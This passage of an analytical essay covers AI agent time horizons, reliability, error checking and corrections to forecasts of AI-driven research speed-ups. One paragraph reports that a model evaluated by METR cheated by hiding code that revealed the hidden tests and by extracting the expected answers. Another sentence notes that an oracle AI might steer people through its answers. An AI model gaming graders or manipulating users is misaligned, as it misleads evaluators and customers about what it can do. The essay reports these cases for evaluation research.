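The rule also predicts the horizon at other success rates. The 80% horizon should be 0.32 times the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon about a seventh of it, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. Each additional nine of reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, divides the horizon by about ten. Under this rule, an agent that completes half of all 16-hour tasks could reach 99% reliability only on tasks of about 14 minutes.

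A factor of 70 is about six doublings. When horizons were doubling every seven months, Ord estimated that agents would reach 99% success on tasks of a given length about four years after they reached 50%. If horizons double every four months, the delay is about two years.

### Testing the rule

The table compares the rule with METR's estimates for three models on its original set of tasks. Ord's paper used the figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and tdo (2025) quoted those for GPT-5 in *tdko's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong.

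| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon by Ord's rule | METR's 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 minutes | 19 minutes | 15 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 137 minutes | 44 minutes | 25 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 93 minutes | 27 minutes |

The rule works fairly well for the oldest model and badly for the newest. Between GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, the 50% horizon more than doubled, while the 80% horizon grew by two minutes.

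Part of the explanation is how METR gets these numbers. It doesn't measure the two horizons separately, but fits one curve to an agent's results on all the tasks and reads both horizons from it. The curve is

P(t) = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β),

where β determines how steeply success falls with length. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, points out that the 80% horizon on this curve is always 4^(−1/β) times the 50% horizon. When β is 1, that is a quarter. The figures for Claude Opus 4.5 imply a β of about 0.6, a much flatter curve. The model failed a fair number of short tasks and completed some very long ones.

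Tasks of the same length clearly aren't all equally hard. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how GPT-5 did on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours. It always succeeded at about a third of them, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. If it had had a 50% chance on every task, six attempts at each would have given all successes or all failures on only 3% of the tasks. Ord's rule can't account for this pattern if all tasks of the same length are equally hard.

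A mixture of easy and hard tasks flattens the curve even when Ord's rule holds for each task. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 20 hours on half of the tasks and 30 minutes on the other half. Its 50% horizon over the whole set is 118 minutes, from which the rule predicts an 80% horizon of 38 minutes. The actual 80% horizon is 21 minutes, because failures on the hard tasks bring the overall success rate below 80% sooner. Ord anticipated this problem in a footnote.

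The mixture matters even more at high success rates. On METR's curve, a model with the figures for Claude Opus 4.5 would be 99% reliable only on tasks of about seven seconds, whereas Ord's rule would give about four minutes. Neither number is a measurement, and Kwa and colleagues (2025), who introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, warned that they had too little data to estimate horizons even at 95%. METR says that measuring a 99% horizon would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and that a few broken tasks could distort the result.

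### Does the risk rise or fall during a task?

In February 2026 Ord withdrew his rule. He concluded that agents' hazard rates "systematically decline as the task goes on", so an agent that gets through the first hour is less likely to fail in the second. Fergus Hamilton had reached a similar result by fitting a more flexible curve, and found that the risk declines even faster for people. Ord had noticed in 2025 that people did better on long tasks than a constant risk would predict, perhaps because they are better at correcting earlier mistakes.

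Zhao objects that a horizon curve can't show how the risk of failure changes during a task, however precisely METR measures the curve. The long tasks that an agent completes tend to be easy for their length, so the risk appears to fall with time even if it stays constant or rises within every task.

Repeated attempts at the same task give better evidence. If the risk per minute is constant, an agent is as likely to complete a one-hour task twice in a row as to complete a two-hour task of the same kind once. The single long success is more likely than the two short ones if the risk falls as the agent goes on, and less likely if it rises.

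With this test, Zhao found no model in METR's data whose risk clearly fell. For all five leading models in the older data, the risk seemed to rise. In the newer data, the result depends on how METR obtained the human times. When Zhao used only tasks METR had timed with real people, none of the ten leading models showed a clear rise.

This is a preprint by one person, who left much of the derivation to AI assistants and then checked it. The test also assumes that attempts at the same task are independent, which nobody can confirm from METR's data. And the risk could rise because a task's difficulty for an AI grows faster than the time it takes a person. Until somebody tests agents on the same task at several lengths, forecasters won't know whether agents fail at long tasks because mistakes accumulate or because the longest tasks also tend to be the hardest.

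### Why horizons above 16 hours are unreliable

METR's tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can score the results. For most tasks, METR pays professionals with an average of about five years' experience to do the same work, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then gives each AI agent six attempts per task.

The two hours in a two-hour horizon are the time human professionals need for a task, and agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete. The horizon doesn't cover everything an employee does in two hours, because the professionals are new to the project. METR compares them to new hires, and somebody who knew the project would often need much less time.

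METR's highest published value on this scale is 16 hours or more, which it added in May 2026 for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. This is because there are too few long tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) introduced a set with 31 long tasks, and METR has measured human times for only five of them and uses estimates for the rest.

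When a model completes most of the longest tasks, its 50% horizon is beyond the range of the data, so METR has to extend the curve to estimate it. Suppose a model completes 80% of four-hour tasks. Its 50% horizon is about 12 hours by Ord's rule, 16 hours if its curve is as steep as Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, and 43 hours if its curve is as flat as Claude Opus 4.5's. Small choices in the analysis then have large effects. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting one mistake in the fitting reduced the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%, but changed those of older models less.

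Cheating has an even larger effect. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic set-up. In one task, the model hid code in its trial submissions that revealed the tests it had to pass. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The model's horizon is about 11 hours if METR counts cheating as failure, but more than 270 hours if METR counts it as success. The second figure mostly measures the model's skill at fooling a grader. A customer who wants working software should use the first figure, and also worry about cheating that METR missed.

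METR published new measurements on 20 November, adding much longer and more open-ended tasks. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues found that the capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but that models are weaker at work that requires judgement. For example, METR asked the models to design new tests for AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, another task that has no automatic grader.

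### Sixteen minutes at OpenAI

Horizons look much shorter in ordinary work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam used OpenAI's and Google's records of how their staff use AI. He calculated that AI reaches 80% success on real tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Estimates based on METR's tasks and general test scores are 33 and 41 times as long.

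Some of the gap comes from differences in how fast people work. An expert who knows the project may work up to ten times as fast as METR's professionals, so a ten-hour task on METR's scale could take her one hour. Naam attributes the remaining factor of three or four to the messiness of real work. His figure for OpenAI would have been lower without an adjustment for ambiguous or impossible requests.

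The records allow another test of Ord's rule, under which doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. OpenAI's agents succeeded on 46% of two- to four-hour tasks, so the rule predicts about 21% for tasks twice as long. They succeeded on 35%, so success again fell more slowly than it would if the risk of failure were constant. But the researchers chose which tasks to delegate, and may have kept the hardest long ones for themselves.

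In November, Epoch AI gave six leading models some of its own staff's work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of them, including the two that lead Epoch's capabilities index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

### What checking can do

The figure of 37% for a hundred steps applies only if nobody catches any errors. Suppose a checker catches nine errors out of ten, and the AI repeats the step each time. The chance of finishing all 100 steps correctly then rises to 90%, even though the AI itself is no better than before. Compilers and automatic tests did this checking in the translation of Bun.

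Checking also helps when it comes only at the end. If each attempt at a task has a 50% chance of success, there is a 94% chance that at least one of four independent attempts will succeed and a perfect checker will find it. If the checker accepts every correct result but also 10% of wrong ones, 9% of the results it accepts are wrong, which may be acceptable for a first draft but not for the design of a bridge.

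Both methods work less well on longer tasks. The table assumes that Ord's rule holds and that attempts are independent.

| Length of the task, in time horizons | Success per attempt | At least one success in four attempts | Share of accepted results that are wrong, if the checker passes one wrong result in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 94% | 9% |
| 2 | 25% | 68% | 23% |
| 4 | 6% | 23% | 60% |
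| 8 | 0.4% | 2% | 96% |

The checker is equally strict in every row, but it becomes less useful because the AI produces so few correct results for it to accept. A company that trusts its reviewers because they did well on short tasks could be badly surprised on long ones.

Checking along the way avoids much of this problem. Suppose an AI has a time horizon of one day and a programmer gives it a four-day job. If she can check perfectly after each day's worth of work, each part needs two attempts on average, so the AI does eight days' worth of work. If she can check only the finished product, the AI needs 16 attempts on average, or 64 days' worth of work.

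METR excludes tasks that people can trivially split into independent pieces, so a thousand one-hour mathematics problems don't count as a thousand-hour task. But even when each step of a task depends on the last, people may be able to check the intermediate results. For example, a builder can inspect the foundations before the walls go up, though a clinical trial offers fewer such checks.

### Mistakes that repeat themselves

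Repeated attempts help less when an AI keeps failing at the same tasks. GPT-5 always solves a third of the two-hour tasks, always fails another third, and has mixed results on the rest. If it succeeded in half of its attempts at the mixed tasks, four attempts per task with a perfect checker would solve 65% of all the tasks, compared with 94% if every task had a 50% success rate per attempt. Even a thousand attempts per task would not get past 67%, because the model would still fail the third that it always fails.

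This pattern is common in METR's data. According to Zhao, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) found that the attempts at a task either all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases. If the attempts had been independent, the figure would have been about 60%. Zhao also cites Alfredo Merlet Echavarría, who calculated the task length at which an agent has a 50% chance of succeeding four times in a row. It was about 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary 50% horizon. With a constant risk, it would have been four times shorter.

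The same correlation makes agents more dependable on the tasks they can do. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* reports OpenAI's claim that GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions on a test of spreadsheet analysis correctly in all five attempts. If every question had been equally hard, the model would have needed 91% accuracy per attempt. If it always got the same questions right and the same ones wrong, 62.5% would be enough. A model of the second kind has a lower average accuracy, but an analyst could learn which questions it gets wrong and do those herself.

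Average accuracy can't distinguish these two cases, so some researchers want to measure reliability separately. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues (2026) divide it into four parts: consistency (getting the same result when a task is repeated), robustness (coping with small changes, such as a reworded instruction), predictability (indicating when the agent is likely to fail) and safety (limiting the harm its failures do). They found that recent large gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability. Their study dates from February, so it can't show whether this still holds for models released since then. They also corrected their measure of consistency after readers found a mistake in an earlier version.

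### Do errors become more random?

Two clocks can be equally inaccurate in different ways. One is always ten minutes slow, an error statisticians call bias. The other is sometimes fast and sometimes slow, which they call variance. Averaging many readings corrects the second clock's error but not the first's.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether very capable AI would fail by consistently pursuing the wrong goal or by being a "hot mess" whose actions serve no goal. They gave models the same task repeatedly and measured their incoherence, defined as the share of error that came from variance. In all the tasks and leading models they examined, failures became more incoherent the longer a model spent reasoning and acting. Larger models were more coherent in some experiments but not in others, so the researchers doubt that size alone will remove the problem.

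This is compatible with METR's data, where agents tend to fail at the same tasks repeatedly, because METR records only whether an attempt failed, and six failed attempts can contain six different mistakes. Whether an AI repeats one mistake or makes many different ones matters when nobody can check the result directly. If it gives the right answer 40% of the time and spreads its wrong answers over many possibilities, the most common answer in a large number of attempts will be right, but if it gives the same wrong answer the other 60% of the time, the most common answer will be wrong. Users can also tell from scattered answers that something is wrong.

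Voting among repeated attempts helps an oracle more than a designer. Ten attempts at a factual question may produce the same answer seven times, which gives the vote a clear winner. Ten engine designs will all differ and can't be averaged into a better one, so a designer depends more heavily on tests.

### The O-ring model

In 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch because a rubber O-ring seal failed in cold weather. Each joint had a backup ring, but the cold stiffened both. Engineers had warned of the danger the night before, but their managers overruled them.

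The economist Michael Kremer named a theory of production after this seal in 1993. In his O-ring model, a product needs many tasks, and its value is proportional to the quality of each one multiplied together:

value = B · q₁ · q₂ · … · qₙ.

B is the value of a perfect product, and each q is the quality of one task, measured as the share of that value it preserves. If a firm does ten tasks at a quality of 95% each, the product keeps about 60% of its possible value. If one task has a quality of zero, the product is worthless however well the firm does the others. Perfecting a task in this model only raises its q to 100%, whereas in the growth models perfect machines can do an unlimited amount of work at a task.

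Good workers are therefore worth most to firms whose other workers are also good. Suppose a flawless machine replaces a worker who does one of ten tasks at 90% quality. The product gains 6.3% of its possible value if the other nine tasks are done at 95% quality, but only 1.3% if they are done at 80%, so the machine is almost five times as valuable to the firm with the better workers.

Gans and Goldfarb, in *O-Ring Automation*, apply this model to machines that take over some of a worker's tasks. Their main addition is that the worker then has more time for the tasks she keeps. Suppose she spends three hours on each of four tasks and does each at a quality of 90%, so the product's quality is 66%. If a machine takes over one task and does it at 88%, she can spend four hours on each of the other three. If a third more time cuts her errors by a quarter, her quality on those tasks rises to 92.5%.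 The product's quality then rises to 70%, even though the machine is slightly worse at its task than she was.

A firm can't decide which tasks to automate by comparing people and machines one task at a time, because automating one task changes the benefit of automating the next. Gans and Goldfarb find that a firm may need to automate several tasks together or none, even if machines improve smoothly. A firm might therefore go years without using AI that is steadily improving, then automate a whole group of tasks at once. Workers may also earn more until machines can do everything, because the tasks they still do affect the value of a better product.

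## How should forecasts be corrected for errors and limits?

A forecaster can correct a forecast that assumes a perfect machine by replacing the false assumptions one at a time and recalculating. In one example, two changes cut the estimated speed-up of research from 225 times to about 7 times. Other corrections raise a forecast, because AI systems keep improving and because a criminal who uses one may need to succeed only once.

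How much correction a forecast needs depends on why the forecaster assumes a perfect machine. The aim may be to simplify a calculation, find an upper limit, prepare for the worst or predict what will actually happen.

### When is it sound to assume a perfect machine?

An economist can set an AI's error rate to zero to make a problem easy enough to solve, but should remove that assumption when possible. This is an example of Galilean idealisation, which the philosopher Michael Weisberg discusses in *Three Kinds of Idealization* (2007). Galileo wanted to know how objects accelerate when nothing resists their fall. He had no vacuum, so he used the least resistance he could get and assumed that the result would be about the same.

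Weisberg also describes minimalist idealisations, which leave out only what makes no difference. Boyle's law, for example, ignores collisions between gas molecules. At low pressure, including them wouldn't change the predictions, so physicists have no reason to add them back. AI errors can sometimes be left out for the same reason. If AI researchers notice their own failed projects, the failures slow the software feedback loop but need not stop it. However, a forecaster has to test whether errors make a difference rather than assume they don't.

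Physics has an example of such a test. In 1913 Niels Bohr described the hydrogen atom as an electron orbiting a fixed nucleus. He ignored relativity, although the electron moves at a noticeable fraction of the speed of light. Arnold Sommerfeld later added relativity, which refined Bohr's energy levels and predicted fine details of the light that hydrogen gives off. Bohr's main results therefore didn't depend on leaving relativity out. The proton in Sommerfeld's version still had no internal structure, because nobody knew yet that it had any.

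Luo and Chua (2026), in *De-Idealizing De-Idealization*, use this case to argue that scientists can check their idealisations piece by piece without a complete description of the world. They quote the philosopher John Earman's rule that an effect isn't genuine if removing the idealisations makes it disappear. Benjamin Jones's finding that breadth matters more than brilliance passes this test. In his model of research, machines that improve tenfold and do half of people's tasks speed up progress more than machines that improve a hundredfold and do a quarter (4.1 times against 3.4). The 225-fold speed-up fails the test because it requires infinite productivity.

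A forecast that uses a perfect machine only as an upper limit doesn't need this correction. Heninger and Johnson use this reasoning in *Superintelligence is not omniscience*, which assumes a mind with arbitrarily large computing power. Whatever that mind can't do, a weaker one can't do either. For example, a four-year drug trial delays both a perfect designer and a real one. Upper limits are much more useful when they are low, as this one is. A health minister learns almost nothing about the next ten years from hearing that research can't speed up by more than 225 times.

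A limit can also mislead if behavior changes suddenly when the machine becomes perfect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science* explains that conclusions about an ideal system carry over to real systems if their behavior gets closer to the ideal system's as they become more like it. For example, the smoother the ice, the more a skater moves as if there were no friction. But some systems have a singular limit, where the ideal case behaves differently from every case near it.

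In Jones and Tonetti's growth model, growth eventually falls back if people keep even 0.03% of the essential tasks forever, but income can become infinite if they keep none. Rounding 0.03% down to zero would therefore completely change a forecast. Similarly, engineers would have to check a bridge designed by an AI that is right 99.9% of the time, but not one designed by an AI they knew to be perfect.

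### Preparing for the worst

A bank can design its defences against a hacker who finds every weakness, even if it doesn't believe such a hacker exists. Planning against a perfect machine in this way is sound when the preparations are affordable and also help against weaker opponents. But planners can focus so much on the worst case that they neglect everything else.

In *The tyranny of the god scenario* (2018), Michael Wulfsohn describes how his thinking was dominated by the "god scenario", the sudden arrival of a superintelligent machine with complete power over humanity. He would have given it a probability much lower than 50%, but other possibilities "felt much less real". He was used to worrying about unlikely but serious threats in his job, which made the scenario easier to accept.

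Research that forced Wulfsohn to think about other scenarios in detail helped him most. He explained in a reply to a reader that he came to worry most about a less dramatic scenario, in which people keep control of AI, several world powers get it at about the same time, and their existing problems remain. He still thought that people should prepare for the god scenario. His account describes only his own thinking, and he had no evidence that the god scenario had led other people to bad decisions, but any forecaster can easily try his remedy by writing out a second and third scenario as fully as the first.

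The cautious assumption about AI also depends on who is making it. A security planner is cautious to assume that AI will be extremely capable. A health minister deciding whether to train more nurses for people with dementia would be reckless to plan on that, because the cautious assumption for her is that AI will not cure Alzheimer's disease by 2040.

### Predicting what will happen

A model that assumes a flawless AI is least useful for literal prediction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that extremely simplified models, often called toy models, usually don't predict well, and that scientists seem to build them for other reasons.

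One reason to use an unrealistic model is to show that something could happen. Biologists once wondered why animals of the same species so often hold back in fights, when the winner of an all-out fight would get the mate or the territory. Many thought restraint must have evolved for the good of the species. The Hawk–Dove game, a mathematical model from 1973, assumes an infinite population that reproduces without sex and meets in random pairs. It showed that natural selection acting on individuals could also produce restraint. Rohwer and Rice (2013), in *Hypothetical Pattern Idealization and Explanatory Models*, point out that the model isn't meant to show how restraint evolved in any actual species.

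A story about AI takeoff can be valuable in the same way, because it shows that a series of events is possible if the story's assumptions hold. It doesn't show how likely those events are, and adding vivid detail doesn't make them more likely.

Forecasters can still predict with simplified models if they use several. Weisberg's third kind of idealisation is building models that contradict each other, each for a different purpose. His example is the US National Weather Service, which uses three inaccurate, incompatible models because it gets the best predictions that way. Someone forecasting AI could compare a model in which chips are the bottleneck with one in which experiments are, and a third in which people can't check results fast enough. They would have less evidence about which model to trust than a meteorologist, who finds out every morning which one did best.

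### From 225 times to 7

Benjamin Jones's formula can show what each correction does. This example, which is an illustration and not a forecast, uses his starting figures, in which machines account for a third of research spending and half of research tasks, with the bottleneck parameter θ at −1. If AI then does 90% of the tasks people do now, and machines are infinitely productive, progress becomes 225 times as fast.

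But suppose people have to check the AI's work, so a fifth of the automated effort stays human. People then keep 28% of their present work, which is the 10% that AI never took over plus a fifth of the other 90%. The ceiling falls from 225 to 29. If machines become ten times as productive instead of infinitely productive, progress speeds up 14 times without checking and about 7 times with it.

Forecasts also need a correction for physical tests, because much of a laboratory's equipment, such as ovens and particle accelerators, may not improve when AI does. The table includes a case where half of today's machine tasks stay as productive as they are now.

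| What the calculation includes | Speed of progress with infinitely productive machines | With machines 10 times as productive |
|---|---|---|
| No checking, and all equipment improves | 225 | 14 |
| A fifth of the automated effort stays human | 29 | 7.4 |
| Half of today's machine tasks get no better | 18 | 6.9 |
| Both corrections | 8.0 | 4.3 |

Dropping the assumption that machines are infinitely productive has the largest effect. On its own, it divides the speed-up by 16, while correcting for slow equipment divides it by 12 and correcting for checking divides it by 8. The corrections overlap, so a forecaster can't multiply them together. In the formula, the cost of progress is the square of a sum to which people and machines both contribute. When machine work is free, people's work makes up the whole sum. Checking multiplies that work by 2.8, which multiplies the cost of progress by nearly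 8. When machines are only ten times as productive, people's work makes up a quarter of the sum before checking is added, and the same checking makes progress less than twice as expensive.

The figure of a fifth is only a guess, and the forecast for a perfect machine is very sensitive to it. If just 5% of the automated effort stays human, the ceiling falls from 225 to 107. With tenfold productivity, the same change lowers the speed-up only from 14 to 12.

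Errors that the AI catches by itself use up machine time instead of people's time. If half of its attempts fail, machines that are ten times as productive are in effect only five times as productive, and the speed-up without checking drops from 14 to 8. But if a forecaster assumes infinite productivity, adding a failure rate of 50%, or even 99%, wouldn't change her result, because the remaining productivity would still be infinite.

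Corrected figures also depend less on θ, which economists know only roughly. If the elasticity of substitution is a quarter instead of one half, the perfect machine speeds up research 37 times, and if it is two thirds, 3,375 times. If productivity rises tenfold and a fifth of the automated effort is still human, the same range of elasticities gives a speedup of between 5 and 11 times.

A sevenfold speed-up is still very large, though it falls short of the tenfold acceleration that Benjamin Jones requires for "transformative" AI. Machines about 20 times as productive would reach that threshold even with the checking.

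### Where would the numbers come from?

The example assumes that AI takes over 90% of research tasks, and a real forecast would need evidence for this. Jones suggests getting this evidence from benchmarks that divide a research project into small tasks. PaperBench, for example, splits the replication of 20 machine-learning papers into 8,316 tasks that a grader can mark one by one. The best AI in the 2025 study could replicate 21% of the work. Today's models would probably do much better, but the method would still work.

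He also warns that most benchmarks report the wrong kind of average. The percentage of questions an AI gets right is an arithmetic mean, which suits an exam, but a rocket or a building can fail because of one mistake. If an AI performs half the tasks perfectly and the other half at a tenth of the required quality, its arithmetic mean is 55% and its harmonic mean is 18%. The harmonic mean is a better guide to whether the rocket will fly, though it could still be too high.

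The list of tasks can change too. The economist Bronwyn Hall, who discussed the paper, looked at particle physics, where computers have radically improved key tasks but people still do a large share of the important ones. New tools can also create new work for people, such as checking what an AI has produced. Benjamin Jones expects laboratories to add this work wherever mistakes are costly. He thinks AI that can reliably check itself may be critical because it would reduce the need for expensive human checkers.

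### More code, but few more releases

Software companies offer an early test of these ideas because AI already does much of their programming. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, and compared those who used AI tools with similar ones who didn't. Tools that complete a line of code as the programmer types raised the number of commits, or saved changes, by 40%. The total gain was 140% with agents that work alongside the programmer and 180% with agents that work on their own.

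Most of this gain did not reach customers. MIT Sloan reports that the extra coding led to 50% more projects but only 30% more releases. In four large app stores, the researchers found a moderate rise in the number of new apps but no rise in total app use. A forecaster who measured output by commits would overstate the gain in releases sixfold.

Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to human bottlenecks. They estimate the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort at 0.25, half the value in Benjamin Jones's main example, which implies stronger bottlenecks. Suppose a release needs coding and other work, such as reviewing the code and deciding what to build, with the same elasticity between the two. If 180% more coding raises releases by 30%, infinitely more coding would raise them by only about 33%. This is rough, since people who spend less time on coding can do more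 of the other work, but it suggests that still faster coding would add little by itself.

Other measures show a similar pattern. Quartz (2026) reports other figures from the same study: 741% more lines of code and 20% more releases. Lines of code are an even poorer measure than commits, because an AI can generate any number of them. He and colleagues (2026) found that the number of pull requests, or proposed changes to a program, doubled at a firm that made AI tools compulsory. That is a large effect, but somebody still has to review the proposals, so the amount of finished software did not necessarily double.

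These results support a large correction for bottlenecks, but they may exaggerate how large it should be. A release can contain more improvements than it used to, which a count of releases would miss. People have limited time to look at their phones, so total app use might not rise even if apps got much better. Most firms also haven't had autonomous agents long enough to reorganise their work around them.

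### Corrections that raise a forecast

Studies can underestimate AI's benefits because of who takes part. METR runs experiments in which programmers do some of their tasks without AI. In February, METR (2026) reported that significantly more programmers were refusing to take part because they didn't want to work without it. If the people who gain most from AI stay away, the measured speed-up will be too small. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which changed who volunteered, and it couldn't reliably measure the time of programmers who ran several agents at once. It thinks AI probably speeds up programmers more than it did in early 2025, but considers its data very weak evidence of how much more.

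Errors also become less common. Using the error rates of 2026 in a forecast for 2030 means assuming that AI will stop improving, which the past year gives little reason to expect. If time horizons keep doubling every four months, they will be 64 times as long in two years. In the research example, people might need to spend 20% of the automated effort on checking at first and only 5% a few years later, which would raise the speed-up from 7 to 12.

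Experts have often been too cautious about such improvements. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys AI experts, says that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. This is a good reason to expect AI to pass tests sooner than the experts predict, but a weaker reason to expect faster growth, because experts who are wrong about test scores could still be right about how slowly better AI leads to new products.

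An oracle also lacks abilities that real systems have, because it only answers questions. An AI agent can run a test, see that its first idea failed and try another. A company can also run a thousand copies of an agent at once, which makes up for a high failure rate when successes are easy to recognise. Even an oracle might influence events by choosing answers that lead people to do what it wants, as a commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Superintelligence is not omniscience* points out.

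Cheaper research may also attract more money. Benjamin Jones's formula keeps the budget fixed, but if a research dollar bought seven times as much progress, many companies would want to spend more. Progress in the formula is at first proportional to spending, so tripling the budget would raise a speed-up of 7 to about 22. The gain would be smaller if every company did this at the same time, since they would compete for the same scientists and laboratories.

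Growth models may also overstate bottlenecks. Bayesian Investor notes that Charles Jones's model assumes production needs a fixed set of tasks. In practice, a company can sometimes do without a task it can't automate. An online shop, for example, doesn't need a robot to serve customers at a counter. Nobody knows how many of the remaining bottlenecks firms could avoid this way. Avoiding them is probably easier in retail than in medicine, where a patient with a broken hip still needs surgery.

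### One success can be enough to do harm

Weak links could be useful if they delay AI's effects. According to Princeton's (2026) summary of a talk on Jones and Tonetti's model, explosive growth may be delayed by 75 years. That might give humanity time to solve its problems with inequality and politics, and to deal with the existential risk from AI.

That would be true only if the dangers came as slowly as the benefits. Charles Jones argues in his own essay that weak links slow the benefits but "may actually speed up the risks". Making a chain stronger requires strengthening all of its weak links, but damaging just one is enough to break it. His example is an AI that is superhuman at programming but no better than people at most other things. Such an AI might add little to economic growth, but a criminal could use it to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory.

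Similarly, errors can matter much more to a defender than to an attacker. Suppose a bank has 100 weaknesses in its software, and an AI has a 99% chance of repairing each one. If the repairs are independent, the chance that all of them succeed is only 37%. A thief whose AI fails in 99% of its attacks has a 95% chance of getting in at least once in 300 independent attempts.

Real attempts aren't fully independent, because an AI that fails to break into one bank will often fail there again for the same reason. But a thief using it can try other banks. Some harms, like useful projects, also need a long series of successes. Making a biological weapon takes many difficult laboratory steps, and errors would slow that work as much as they slow a drug company's. The asymmetry is therefore strongest for attacks that are easy to repeat and need little physical work, such as hacking and fraud.

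Failed attacks can also expose the attacker. If each of a thief's attempts has a 1% chance of success and a 2% chance of getting her caught, she has a one-in-three chance of succeeding before the police stop her. Doubling the chance of catching her on each attempt lowers that to one in five, even if her AI gets no worse.
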